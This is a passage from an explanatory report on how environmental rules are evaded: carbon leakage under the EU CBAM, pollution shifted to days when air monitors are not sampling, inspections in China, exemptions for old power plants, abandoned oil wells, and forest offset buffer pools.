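Many of the studies also cover short periods, and the effects may take longer to appear. Owners don't abandon a working steel mill the year after a carbon price takes effect, and in the US counties the gap in employment took fifteen years to reach its full size. However, some studies of the Chinese pilots found effects on investment within three years.

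The most serious gap is leakage through fuel prices. If European factories burn less gas and coal, fuel becomes slightly cheaper for everyone, including the unregulated firms that researchers use as a comparison, so difference-in-differences misses the effect. Nobody could find the leaked emissions directly either, because they would be spread across the world. If a quarter of the 5.4 million tonnes that French manufacturers saved each year leaked this way, it would add 1.35 million tonnes to global emissions of more than 30 billion.

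Colmer and colleagues conclude that the EU scheme reduced global emissions. That is probably right, since leakage through fuel prices alone would have to reach 100 per cent to cancel the cut. But their tests can't show how much of the 5.4 million tonnes was a net reduction in global emissions. Only a model can estimate that at present, and the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumption about fuel supply. Daubanes and colleagues' model, for example, gives a leakage rate of 42 per cent from switching between coal and gas, but they warn that higher American coal exports and more gas production worldwide could push the total above 100 per cent.

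The studies of firms also leave out some of the ways a carbon price can lower emissions abroad. If a European carbon price leads to a cheaper electric furnace that Indian mills adopt ten years later, none of these studies will include the resulting cut in emissions. Chen and colleagues found no usable measurements of leakage through technology.

### The EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports

Free permits cost governments the revenue they could have raised by selling them. Bruegel cites an estimate that 15 industrial sectors made windfall profits of €26 billion to €46 billion from the EU scheme between 2008 and 2019, partly by charging customers for permits they had received free. The EU is therefore gradually replacing free permits with a charge on imports, the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). The CBAM launched in 2023 and has been fully in force since January 2026, according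 to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026).

The charge applies to imported iron and steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers have to buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at the price of an EU permit. At €80 a tonne, for example, the full charge on 1,000 tonnes of steel that caused 2,000 tonnes of emissions would be €160,000. If the foreign steelmaker had paid a carbon price of €20 a tonne at home, the importer could deduct €40,000. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the European Commission set detailed rules for these deductions in November and included Turkey's trading system by name. The deduction gives other governments a reason to introduce their own carbon price, because they then keep revenue that would otherwise go to the EU.

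Border charges deal with only part of the leakage. They make competition between foreign and European steel more equal inside the EU, but they don't help a European mill that sells to customers elsewhere. They also don't stop fuel prices from falling. To do that, governments would have to restrict fuel production as well as consumption. In the coal example, if the regulated countries had also closed mines producing 10 million tonnes a year, the price would have stayed the same and nobody else would have burned more. Chen and colleagues suggest taxing fossil fuel extraction for this purpose.

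The charge is itself a partial rule, because as originally designed it applies to steel but to few of the products made from it. Böning and colleagues warned in 2023 that this would leave companies a way to avoid the charge. A European company that used to buy foreign steel and turn it into machine parts could import the finished parts instead and pay nothing. The emissions would be the same, and Europe would lose the manufacturing. A foreign steelmaker with one clean mill and one dirty mill could also send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere, without changing how it makes either.

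On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the mechanism, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the deal would also extend the charge to more goods. Iceland and Norway will apply the mechanism from January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026). If the modelling studies are right, covering more goods and countries should reduce leakage.

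Many developing countries object to the charge. India and South Africa have criticised the EU for imposing it without their agreement, according to Alfonso Medinilla's chapter *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* in the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report (2026), and critics consider it unfair to countries still building up their industry. Medinilla also sees an opportunity for countries with cheap renewable electricity, whose producers could sell low-carbon steel or fertiliser to Europe at an advantage.

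The charge is less than a year old, and there is little good evidence about its effects. *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows* (Silva, 2026) quotes a consultant at EY who believes that border charges are already changing where steel goes. *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das, 2026) describes added costs and weaker European demand for small Indian steel exporters. Both accounts are plausible, but neither separates the effects of the charge from those of other influences on steel demand, such as tariffs and the state of the European economy. Even a fall in Indian exports to Europe wouldn't show that emissions had fallen, because Indian mills could sell the same steel to other customers and emit as much as before.

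## Monitor and satellite data on pollution moved to unwatched days

Pollution registers and trade figures usually give totals for a year or more, so they can't show whether a plant ran cleaner on some days than on others. Official air monitors can detect daily differences, but many run only on some days and miss any pollution that plants move to the other days. Researchers therefore need a separate instrument that also measures when the official monitors are off.

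Comparing watched and unwatched days can mislead. Regulators often send inspectors because of a leak or a complaint, so inspected days may be dirtier than average even if inspections reduce pollution. The best evidence comes from monitoring dates chosen without regard to expected pollution.

### A monitor that runs one day in six

The United States has had such dates for decades. Monitoring sites traditionally measure airborne particles by drawing air through a filter, which a technician must collect and a laboratory must weigh. To save money, EPA lets many sites sample only every third or sixth day. In 1993 it estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily sampling. The sites follow a national calendar, which EPA used to publish online before each year began. Because the six-day cycle is one day shorter than a week, the sampling day falls equally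 often on each day of the week. Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so if pollution does, monitoring is the likely reason.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) looked for this pattern in data from a NASA satellite that passes overhead at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight particles in the air block. He studied 1,193 sites where a monitor ran one day in six between 2001 and 2013. The air around these sites contained 1.6 per cent more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was roughly level across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the sixth, when the monitor ran.

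The satellite takes one reading a day and can't measure through cloud. It measures the whole column of air above a square 10 kilometres wide, while people breathe only the bottom of it. These flaws make the data noisy, but they shouldn't vary with the monitoring schedule. If plants near the monitor clean up the most, averaging over the square would make the gap between monitored and unmonitored days look smaller than it is at the monitor.

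Zou checked the result in several ways. There was no gap at the more than 800 sites that measure hazardous chemicals, mostly on the same calendar, but face no air-quality standard. Sites that measure particles every day also showed no gap, but this is weaker evidence because the margin of error includes a gap of 1.6 per cent. The most convincing check uses 490 one-in-six-day sites that closed. The national calendar continued, so Zou knew when each site would have taken samples. The gap was 2.1 per cent while the sites were open and roughly zero after they closed.

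### Postponed pollution and suppressed pollution

A gap between watched and unwatched days doesn't show that any pollution moved. Suppose a plant normally emits 10 tonnes a day but cuts this to 4 on the monitored day. It might simply emit less that day, or it might put off the other 6 tonnes and spread them over the next five days:

| | Monitored day | Each of the other five days | Six-day total |
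|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Pollution suppressed | 4 | 10 | 54 |
| Pollution postponed | 4 | 11.2 | 60 |

The monitor records 4 tonnes in both cases, and a regulator who assumes every day is the same will estimate a total of 24 tonnes. But only postponement makes the other days dirtier. Its leakage rate is 100 per cent, while that of suppression is zero, and suppression slightly reduces total pollution. Suppression can do harm indirectly, by letting a county pass a standard it should have failed and so escape stricter rules.

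A researcher can separate the two only by knowing how dirty the unwatched days would have been without the monitor. Zou estimated this by comparing each closed site with an average of 31 sites in the same state that stayed open. If plants had been postponing pollution, the old unmonitored days should have become cleaner after the monitor closed. Pollution on those days showed no clear change, while pollution on the old monitored days rose by about 2.4 per cent. Zou concludes that plants or local governments had mostly been suppressing pollution.

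That is probably right, but the test could miss some postponement. If plants had moved the whole cut to the other five days, each of those days would have received a fifth of it, or about half a per cent of average pollution. In two of Zou's three versions of the analysis, the estimate for unmonitored days is too imprecise to rule out a change that small. Postponement would make unmonitored days cleaner after the closure, though, and the central estimates all show them slightly dirtier. Owners can also put harm off for years, until a rule no longer applies, and a study of a six-day cycle can't detect that.

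### High-pollution periods and city warnings

The gap was much larger when a county risked failing the standard. It exceeded 7 per cent when the county's average level of fine particles in the previous month was above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. When the air had recently been well below the limit, Zou found no gap. Pollution two or more months earlier, or in later months, made no difference.

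This suggests that somebody was reacting to the readings. Zou suspects local governments, because factories don't usually see last month's results, and a single factory in a county with many polluters would gain little by cleaning up alone. Local governments may also lose federal money for roads if the county fails.

Public warnings are one visible sign of local agencies' decisions. Agencies issue them when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013. On an average day a city had about a 1 per cent chance of issuing one, and the chance was about a tenth higher on monitored days. The warnings have some effect. In the San Francisco Bay Area, for example, they reduced traffic by about 3 per cent.

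But the warnings explain almost none of the pollution gap. A tenth of 1 per cent is one extra warning in roughly 900 monitored days. Even if each extra warning cut pollution by 7 per cent, average pollution would fall by less than 0.01 per cent. The warnings are evidence that some local governments had the schedule in mind, but most of the 1.6 per cent gap must come from something else, which Zou could not observe directly.

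Factories are the most obvious possible cause of the gaps. Counties with many makers of wood products were more likely to be among the tenth of counties with the largest gaps. These factories typically use only about 60 per cent of their capacity, so they can slow down for a day more easily than a coal-fired power station that runs around the clock. The spare capacity would also let them catch up the next day, so it would not be surprising if they postponed some production.

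### The EPA Inspector General's study

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (September 2025) found larger gaps in estimated fine-particle levels between days when monitoring sites were online and days when they were offline. From 2014 to 2020, estimated levels were about 4 per cent higher on offline days at sites scheduled to monitor daily, and about 9 per cent higher at sites scheduled to monitor every third day. The result for sites scheduled to monitor every sixth day was inconclusive.

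The office also tested 877 sites one by one. Of the 423 that ran intermittently, 151 (35.7 per cent) had significantly worse air when offline, and only 17 had significantly better air. Daily sites showed no such imbalance, with 22 worse and 24 better. Altogether, 173 sites had worse air when offline. Accounting for the gap would move 31 of these (18 per cent) from meeting the 2024 annual standard to failing it.

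These results don't fit well with Zou's. Zou found no clear gap at one-in-three-day sites and could rule out a gap even half as large as the one at one-in-six-day sites. The two studies cover different years, but the difference in methods probably explains more of the disagreement. Zou went by the monitoring schedule, while the Inspector General's office went by when sites were actually online, so it counted a day when a monitor broke down as offline even if monitoring was scheduled.

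The national comparison also did not control for season or weather, and the office did not remove days with wildfire smoke, which EPA can exclude when it judges whether an area meets the standard. At one site in California, pollution averaged 13.5 micrograms per cubic metre higher when the monitor was offline. That difference is larger than the annual limit of 9, and smoke seems a likelier cause than factories scheduling their work around the monitor. The pollution estimates come from a model that combines satellite and weather data with ground monitor readings. If the model is less accurate on days when the local monitor provides no reading, that alone could create a gap.

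The office acknowledges many of these limits and says its results do not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site. But it describes an allegation from Texas, where the state gave a company air readings every five minutes. According to a media report, the company used them to adjust its emissions and reduce what a nearby monitor detected. Oklahoma gave another of the company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after receiving the same kind of allegation.

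Even if the gaps are real, the study can't show whether pollution was postponed or readings were suppressed, because it doesn't estimate how dirty the offline days would otherwise have been. The 151 sites are best treated as places to investigate.

EPA disputed the findings, saying its own analyses did not support them, but it did not share those analyses with the Inspector General's office. Industry representatives had told EPA that adjusting production to the monitoring schedule would not be profitable. EPA nevertheless accepted the office's two recommendations, which were to restrict who receives the schedule and to screen sites regularly against other pollution data. It had already decided in December 2024 to stop posting future schedules on its public website, and it promised a screening tool for fine particles by the end of January 2026.

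### Monitors switched off on bad days

A daily monitor is scheduled to record every day, so a missing reading means that something went wrong or somebody turned the monitor off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether readings were missing more often when officials expected bad air.

The research began with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, and the monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed.

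The monitor's longer record is more suspicious. Jersey City issued 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014, based on official forecasts. The monitor normally captured about 88 per cent of its readings, but that share fell by 28 percentage points on alert days.

Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors across the country. With so many tests, dozens of monitors would look suspicious by chance, so they compared each monitor's record with what it would show for randomly chosen dates and adjusted for the number of tests. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in at least 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor in a nonattainment county was 64 per cent more likely to look suspicious than one elsewhere in the same state.

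The problem seems limited to a small share of monitors. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a preliminary 2022 EPA analysis in which 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites were missing more data on high-pollution days than on other days. EPA found no such tendency in the network as a whole.

Federal rules make this behaviour possible because a monitor can typically miss a quarter of its required samples in any three-month period, and EPA normally ignores the missing days. EPA officials who saw Mu and colleagues' results suggested that agencies might be doing maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The researchers doubt this, because the monitors then missed the episode.

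Switching off a monitor changes the pollution record, but not how much factories and cars emit or when they emit it. The harm comes later, if the county avoids rules that would have cleaned its air. Mu and colleagues estimate the lost health benefits at about $67 million for each suspicious monitor.

### Month-long inspections in China

Researchers can track pollution in China before, during and after an inspection, because the national air monitors run continuously. From 2016 to 2017 the central government sent inspection teams to the provinces for about a month at a time. They punished more than 29,000 companies and held almost 18,000 officials accountable. The order of the visits does not seem to have depended on pollution, so places not yet visited are a reasonable comparison.

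*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) used readings from the monitors nearest to 973 coal-fired plants. Sulphur dioxide fell by about a quarter while inspectors were present, then returned to its earlier level over the following months. In the final estimates, published in 2023, concentrations were 25 to 52 per cent lower during inspections and reverted by 54 to 62 per cent afterwards.

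The second pair of figures could mean that more than half of the improvement disappeared, or that concentrations rose by more than half from their low point. On the second reading, a fall of 25 per cent followed by a rise of 54 per cent would leave the air about 16 per cent dirtier than before the inspection, which would suggest that polluters had postponed emissions. The 2020 draft supports the first, more benign reading, because sulphur dioxide returned to its old level but did not exceed it.

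The way plants cut their emissions also points to suppression. About 80 per cent of them already had scrubbers, which cost money to run and are easy to switch off. Karplus and Wu estimated output from nitrogen oxide emissions at plants without equipment to remove them. Output fell by only 3 to 7 per cent during inspections, so most of the drop in sulphur dioxide must have come from running the scrubbers. The sulphur that a scrubber catches during an inspection doesn't go up the chimney a month later, although some may end up in the plant's wastewater, as at Hatfield's Ferry.

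However, the plants may have postponed some of their output. In the 2020 draft, output was 3 to 6 per cent above its earlier level for nearly six months after the inspections, and Karplus and Wu suggest that plants were catching up on their annual production schedules. Catching up can't explain the whole increase, because the extra output, using the midpoint of each range, adds up to about four times what the plants gave up during the inspections. Traffic also produces nitrogen oxides and may have distorted the estimate. In the final version, plants owned by local governments appear instead to have reduced output after inspections, so the evidence for postponement is weak.

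Plants controlled by the central or provincial government returned to their old emissions fastest. Karplus and Wu think this is because city officials struggle to enforce rules against companies that outrank them, so these plants faced weaker enforcement once the inspectors left.

Other researchers disagree about how long the improvement lasted. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that some of it persisted across inspected provinces, mainly for sulphur dioxide and coarser particles. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports no significant fall in sulphur dioxide. Both used data for whole cities or provinces, where power plant emissions mix with those from many other sources, so Karplus and Wu's readings are a better guide to what coal plants did.

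Companies may also clean up for visitors who have no power to fine them. Wei, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Spotlight*, used satellite-based estimates to study 30,948 investor visits to Chinese factories. The excess of fine-particle pollution at a site over local background levels was about 16 per cent lower on the day of a visit. It quickly returned to normal afterwards but did not overshoot, which again suggests suppression. Satellite heat readings showed no matching fall in production, so the factories had probably turned up their pollution controls. The drop was only about 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre, too small to make a noticeable difference to anyone's health, but its timing is evidence of how managers behave.

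### Clean-up near automated monitors

Monitoring pollution every day can still leave some places unwatched. Between 2012 and 2014, China installed automated monitors that send their readings directly to the central government, partly to stop cities from falsifying data. In *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used satellite data to compare areas near the monitors with areas farther away. After automation, pollution near the monitors was 3.2 per cent lower relative to the other areas.

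Local officials were fairly open about focusing on the areas near monitors. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the study, reports that 121 official documents from 72 cities mention measures near monitors, such as limits on traffic, coal use and dust. Satellites also detected signs of industrial activity about 10 per cent less often within 3 kilometres of a monitor, and the air there became more humid, perhaps because cities sprayed water to keep dust down. Cities that had manipulated data under the old system had larger gaps between monitored and unmonitored areas.

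The study found no clear effect on average pollution across whole cities. This does not show that the pollution moved, because the local improvement could hardly have shown up in a citywide average. The clean zones around ten monitors, each 3 kilometres in radius, cover at most 283 square kilometres. If the city and its surroundings cover 10,000 square kilometres, a 3.2 per cent cut in those zones reduces the average by less than 0.1 per cent.

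The improvement shrank steadily with distance from the monitor and approached zero beyond about 120 kilometres, but pollution did not rise farther out. So officials seem to have concentrated their clean-up near the monitors rather than pushed pollution elsewhere. Some factories may still have moved work out of the monitored zone, since a small increase spread over a large area would be hard to detect.

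### Unpredictable or continuous monitoring

If a regulator picked sampling days at random and told nobody in advance, the plant in the earlier example would have to emit 4 tonnes every day to record 4 tonnes on the monitored day. But technicians have to visit each site to handle the filters, so somebody local has to know the date. Zou points out that the schedule may not stay secret if local governments are helping to game it.

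EPA's decision to take its sampling calendar offline has the same weakness. A more basic problem is that as long as sites sample at fixed intervals, anyone who learns one date can work out the later ones by counting forward three or six days at a time.

More frequent sampling may help. Zou's results suggest that sampling every third day instead of every sixth removes most of the gap, although there was some evidence of gaming at one-in-three-day sites far from any daily monitor. The Inspector General's estimate of a 9 per cent gap at one-in-three-day sites is another reason for caution, despite its problems.

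Continuous monitors run every day, and they no longer cost more than filter-based ones. The EPA Office of Inspector General puts the average annual cost at about $22,000 for a continuous monitor and $41,000 for a filter-based one. Many agencies have already switched. The share of American fine-particle sites that run intermittently fell from 58 per cent in 2014 to 20 per cent in 2023.

Agencies can still turn off a continuous monitor. Mu and colleagues suggest that EPA estimate the missing readings from nearby monitors instead of ignoring them, so that a shutdown on a high-pollution day would no longer improve a county's record. Mu and colleagues could estimate only about 39 per cent of missing fine-particle readings this way, because the others had no suitable monitor close enough. Satellites could help fill the remaining gaps and also show whether the air is dirtier away from the monitors.

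Better data also have to lead to penalties. China's central government received the monitor readings automatically, so it could see sulphur dioxide rising again after its inspectors left, but the plants still went back to their old emissions. Wu found in *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections* that a second round of inspections two years later had less effect, as plants learned how seriously to take it. Karplus and Wu (2019) argue that plants will run their scrubbers all year only if the threat of scrutiny continues between inspections.

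## Evidence on harms put off until a rule no longer applies

Chinese coal plants returned to their old emissions within months of an inspection, soon enough for the same monitors to record the change. Other harms take years or decades to appear, and by then the permit may have lapsed, the company may have dissolved, and nobody may be checking. The best-studied cases are old power plants that owners keep running under an exemption, oil wells that drillers abandon, and forests that burn after their owners have sold carbon credits for them. Economists have also looked for the opposite, a rush to pollute before an announced rule takes effect.

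### Old cars and power plants exempt from the rules for new ones

Many American laws set strict standards for new equipment and mild standards, or none, for equipment already in use. Building a filter into a new plant usually costs less than fitting one to an old plant, and changing the rules after somebody has invested seems unfair. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005, the discussion paper version of a 2006 law-journal article) adds a political reason. Existing firms gain from a rule that makes it expensive for competitors to enter, and a factory that hasn't been built has no workers to oppose the rule. In the 1960s, California car owners successfully fought a requirement to fit pollution controls to the cars they already had, while future buyers of new cars had no similar lobby.

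In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht described how a stricter emissions standard for new cars could keep old cars on the road longer. An owner scraps a broken car if the repair would cost more than it adds to the car's value. Suppose a car is worth $500 as scrap and would be worth $3,000 after a $2,800 repair. The repair would add only $2,500, so the owner scraps the car. Now suppose a stricter standard makes new cars more expensive, so some buyers turn to used ones and the repaired car's value rises to $3,400. The repair would then add $2,900, so the owner fixes the car. If old cars pollute much more than new ones, the stricter standard can raise total emissions until the old cars wear out.

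Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, found that owners scrap about 7 per cent fewer used cars when the cars' value rises by 10 per cent. In a model of fuel-economy standards, this response cancels only 13 to 16 per cent of the expected fuel savings. Exhaust standards also seem to have achieved a lot despite the exemption. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues credit the standards with most of a 99 per cent fall in new American cars' emissions per mile since 1967, but criticise them for giving owners no reason to scrap older vehicles.

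Power plants last much longer than cars. In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, a permit process that in practice forced anyone building a large coal boiler for a utility to install a scrubber. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners made major modifications. Lawmakers expected boilers to close after about 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants already more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 40 per cent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

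That alone proves little, since lawmakers may have underestimated how long a boiler lasts. Bialek and colleagues therefore compared exempt boilers with boilers that had to comply. They controlled for the boilers' characteristics and for state limits on sulphur dioxide, which they compiled back to 1970. The federal rules varied with a boiler's size and use as well as its age, which helped the comparison. In the published version, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) estimate that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year, equivalent to nearly seven weeks of continuous running.

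A 60 per cent fall would cut the share of boilers retired each year from about 4 per cent to 1.6 per cent. If the rate stayed constant, 62 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running after 30 years at the lower rate, compared with 29 at the higher one.

A weakness of the comparison is that the exempt boilers are also older. Older boilers should retire sooner, so an imperfect correction for age would tend to hide the effect. But plants from different decades also differ in location and sturdiness, which could distort the result in either direction.

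Bialek-Gregory and colleagues compare the exemption with a rule that covers every boiler, whereas displacement means an increase in pollution compared with no rule at all. Some of the gap in retirement may come from scrubber costs closing the regulated boilers early. They estimate the damage from the exemption at up to $2.5 billion a year, but part of that is from pollution that old boilers would have emitted without the rule. The estimate in the 2022 draft was up to $65 billion, for emissions in 1998. Even if the two versions cover different years, a 26-fold difference is a good reason not to rely heavily on either number.

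The draft also found that the exemption mattered less in nonattainment counties and in states with strict sulphur rules, where old boilers faced other limits.

An owner who modernises an exempt plant risks losing the exemption. Stavins argued in Grist that owners therefore put off maintenance, and that this disincentive to invest left the environment worse off. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, tested this using a period of tougher enforcement. Owners spent less on their old plants, but the working-paper version reports no discernible effect on how the plants operated. So there is fairly good evidence that the exemption kept old boilers running, but little evidence that it made them run worse.

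### Oil wells that outlast their owners

An oil well, unlike an exempt power plant, may have no owner whom a later rule could reach. A well that has stopped producing can leak methane and contaminate groundwater unless someone seals, or "plugs", it. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), and the cost comes due when the well no longer earns money. A driller with few assets can declare bankruptcy and leave the well to the state. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't collect money that a firm doesn't have.

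One remedy is a bond, which guarantees money for the clean-up even if the driller disappears. Suppose plugging a well will cost $50,000, and the driller will have only $5,000 left when the oil runs out. Without a bond, abandoning the well costs the driller at most $5,000, and the public pays the rest. If the driller has to deposit $50,000 before drilling and gets it back only after plugging the well, abandoning the well costs as much as plugging it.

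Small drillers rarely have that much cash, so many would instead pay an insurer a yearly premium to guarantee the money. This gives the driller a less direct incentive to plug the well, because plugging it doesn't get the premium back. But the insurer might have to pay the $50,000, so it has a reason to check the driller's finances and safety record. It might charge $500 a year if it estimates a 1 per cent annual chance of having to pay, and $5,000 if it estimates a 10 per cent chance. A risky driller charged $5,000 a year would have to sell or close a well that earns only $3,000.

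Texas passed a law in 2001 that required all its drillers to have a bond or similar guarantee. Each driller had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months and firms couldn't change them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare the output, at any point in that year, of firms that already had a bond with that of similar firms still waiting to renew.

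Boomhower's online appendix reports that 28.3 per cent of the smallest fifth of drilling firms left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5 per cent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share rose only from 7.0 to 7.1 per cent. Output at small firms fell by about 5 per cent. Small firms also transferred unusually many of their leases, mostly around their renewal dates, and most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. In this case, the rule reduced harm partly by moving work to other firms.

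After the rule, firms that went out of business also abandoned fewer wells, about 0.025 for each lease they had operated, down from about 0.08. The total fell from roughly 16 abandoned wells a month to 3. Weighting firms by their number of leases, so that larger firms counted for more, Boomhower found that the abandonment rate fell by 65 per cent.

This part of the study compares departing firms before and after the rule, so higher oil prices could explain the fall in abandonment if they made old wells worth keeping. Boomhower checked this by comparing Texas with Louisiana, where drillers faced the same world market but no new bond rule. The share of departing firms that abandoned any wells fell by 4.6 percentage points in Texas relative to Louisiana, almost the same as the 4.7-point fall in Texas alone.

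Well blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69 per cent in Texas, or 51 per cent compared with Louisiana. It's less clear that the bonds caused this. Boomhower dates the change from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any driller had to comply. Drillers may have been improving their records to get lower premiums, but the analysis in the appendix can't separate this effect from other changes in how the industry drilled.

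### Why Texas still has thousands of abandoned wells

The Texas rule did not end the problem. In May 2025 the state had more than 150,000 inactive wells, and nearly 8,900 of them had no owner because the company was bankrupt or no longer existed. Mother Jones (2025) reported more than 10,000 of these orphan wells that December. "We have more orphan wells coming on than we are plugging," the head of the state regulator said in The Texas Tribune's *Texas has thousands of abandoned oil and gas wells* (2025). At least eight abandoned wells in West Texas had blown out since late 2024, and one of them left a sinkhole 200 feet wide. Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* that the state's bill for cleaning up such wells has reached a record $202 million.

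Bonds are often too small. *Managing Environmental Liability*, by Ho and co-authors, found that in 11 of the 13 states it examined, the required bond would not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. In Texas, bonds covered a sixth of clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Waves of Abandonment* (2021). If the driller in the example had deposited $10,000 instead of $50,000, walking away would still save up to $35,000. The Texas rule probably worked as well as it did because drillers had to persuade an insurer to take them on, and the riskiest couldn't do that even for a small bond.

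A large company can also sell its old wells to a small one that is more likely to go bankrupt. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8 per cent changed hands in a typical year, and low-earning wells tended to go to smaller firms. Five years after being sold, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that their owners had kept. The gap was about 9 points between wells that large firms sold to small ones and wells that large firms kept.

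Some wells are sold for reasons other than avoiding the cost of plugging them. A small firm with low costs can run a weak well profitably, and wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production. Sellers may also have picked the wells that were hardest to plug, in which case some of the gap would have appeared without a sale. The results show where unplugged wells end up, but Boomhower's study of the bond rule is stronger evidence of why they end up there.

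Remnant, a small company that took over old wells in New Mexico in 2015, briefly increased their output. It filed for bankruptcy within four years and, by ProPublica's count, left behind 401 wells, a few of them still pumping.

Many more wells could follow. About 99,000 Texas oil wells, roughly two-thirds of those still active, produce fewer than 10 barrels a day, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). One operator told reporters that it was struggling to break even, let alone pay for plugging. From September 2027, Texas must enforce a new 15-year limit on leaving wells inactive, The Texas Tribune reports. The limit gives regulators a date to act, but it won't help them recover plugging costs from a company that has already spent the money.

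### Forest carbon that burns after its owner has sold the credit

California lets companies cover some of their emissions by buying credits from forest owners elsewhere in the United States, who earn them for storing carbon in trees. Those emissions affect the atmosphere more or less permanently, but the stored carbon can be released if the trees burn. The state therefore requires forest owners to put roughly 20 per cent of their credits into a reserve called the buffer pool, which is supposed to cover losses for 100 years.

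Suppose a factory uses 1,000 credits to justify emitting 1,000 tonnes, and ten years later a fire releases 600 tonnes from the forest that earned them. The state then cancels 600 credits from the pool. Those credits represent carbon stored in other forests, and nobody can use them to justify emissions once they are cancelled, so the accounts still balance. If the pool were empty, nothing would offset the 600 tonnes, and 60 per cent of the original benefit would be lost.

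Researchers at CarbonPlan, a non-profit group, and other institutions estimated in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (Badgley and colleagues, 2022) that wildfires had used up nearly a fifth of the pool in less than a decade. These losses equalled at least 95 per cent of what forest owners had contributed to cover a century of fires. These proportions imply that only about 4 of every 100 credits went towards fire risk. A single tree disease, sudden oak death, could use up everything set aside for disease and insects.

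The pool also matches contributions to risk much less carefully than an insurer would. REDD-Monitor (2022) quotes the researchers' complaint that a forest in upstate New York gets the same fire rating as one in the arid West, and that the ratings ignore the increase in fires as the climate warms. Owners of fire-prone land therefore get a better deal, which may have attracted more of them, although this is inferred from the pool's design, not measured.

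Later reports mostly support the warning. In August 2023, after news that the 2021 Bootleg Fire would end one Oregon project, Badgley (2023) concluded in *Another buffer pool update* that the buffer pool's fire portion had almost surely run out. By that November, *Nearly a third of California's forest offset buffer pool has gone up in smoke* put the losses at close to a third of the whole pool. Badgley (2024) reports in *California's shrinking buffer pool* that, according to official figures, the pool then shrank by more than 3.4 million credits in one quarter and by 0.97 million in the next. A record number of participating forests burned in 2024, according to *Increasingly active wildfire seasons threaten the sustainability of forest-backed carbon offset programs*.

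The pool as a whole had not run out at the time of those reports. The state can cover fire losses with credits set aside for other risks, and new projects keep adding to the pool. The researchers object that credits meant to last a century were used up in a decade.

Forest owners didn't choose the fires, so these losses are not evidence that anyone responded to a rule by moving harm into the future. The trees might have burned without the programme too, but the programme added the factory's emissions, which it allowed in exchange for storage that turned out to be temporary.

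### Burning more coal before a limit begins

An announced rule might also increase harm before it takes effect. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued in 2008 that climate policies can lead the owners of coal, oil and gas to sell their fuel sooner, which he called the "green paradox". Suppose a mine owner can earn $20 from a tonne of coal today, or the equivalent of $22 by waiting five years. The owner will wait, but if the government announces a limit that will reduce the later profit to $10, the owner will sell now. When many owners do the same, coal becomes cheaper, and power stations burn more of it until the limit begins.

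Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) describe *Should we be worried about the green paradox?* as the first empirical test of that paradox. President George H. W. Bush signed the Acid Rain Program, a cap on sulphur dioxide from power plants, in November 1990. It took effect in January 1995 for 263 of the dirtiest generating units, leaving more than four years in which emissions could rise first. They tested whether coal prices fell during that time, and whether plants burned more coal or switched to coal with more sulphur. Their 2012 working paper describes the results in detail.

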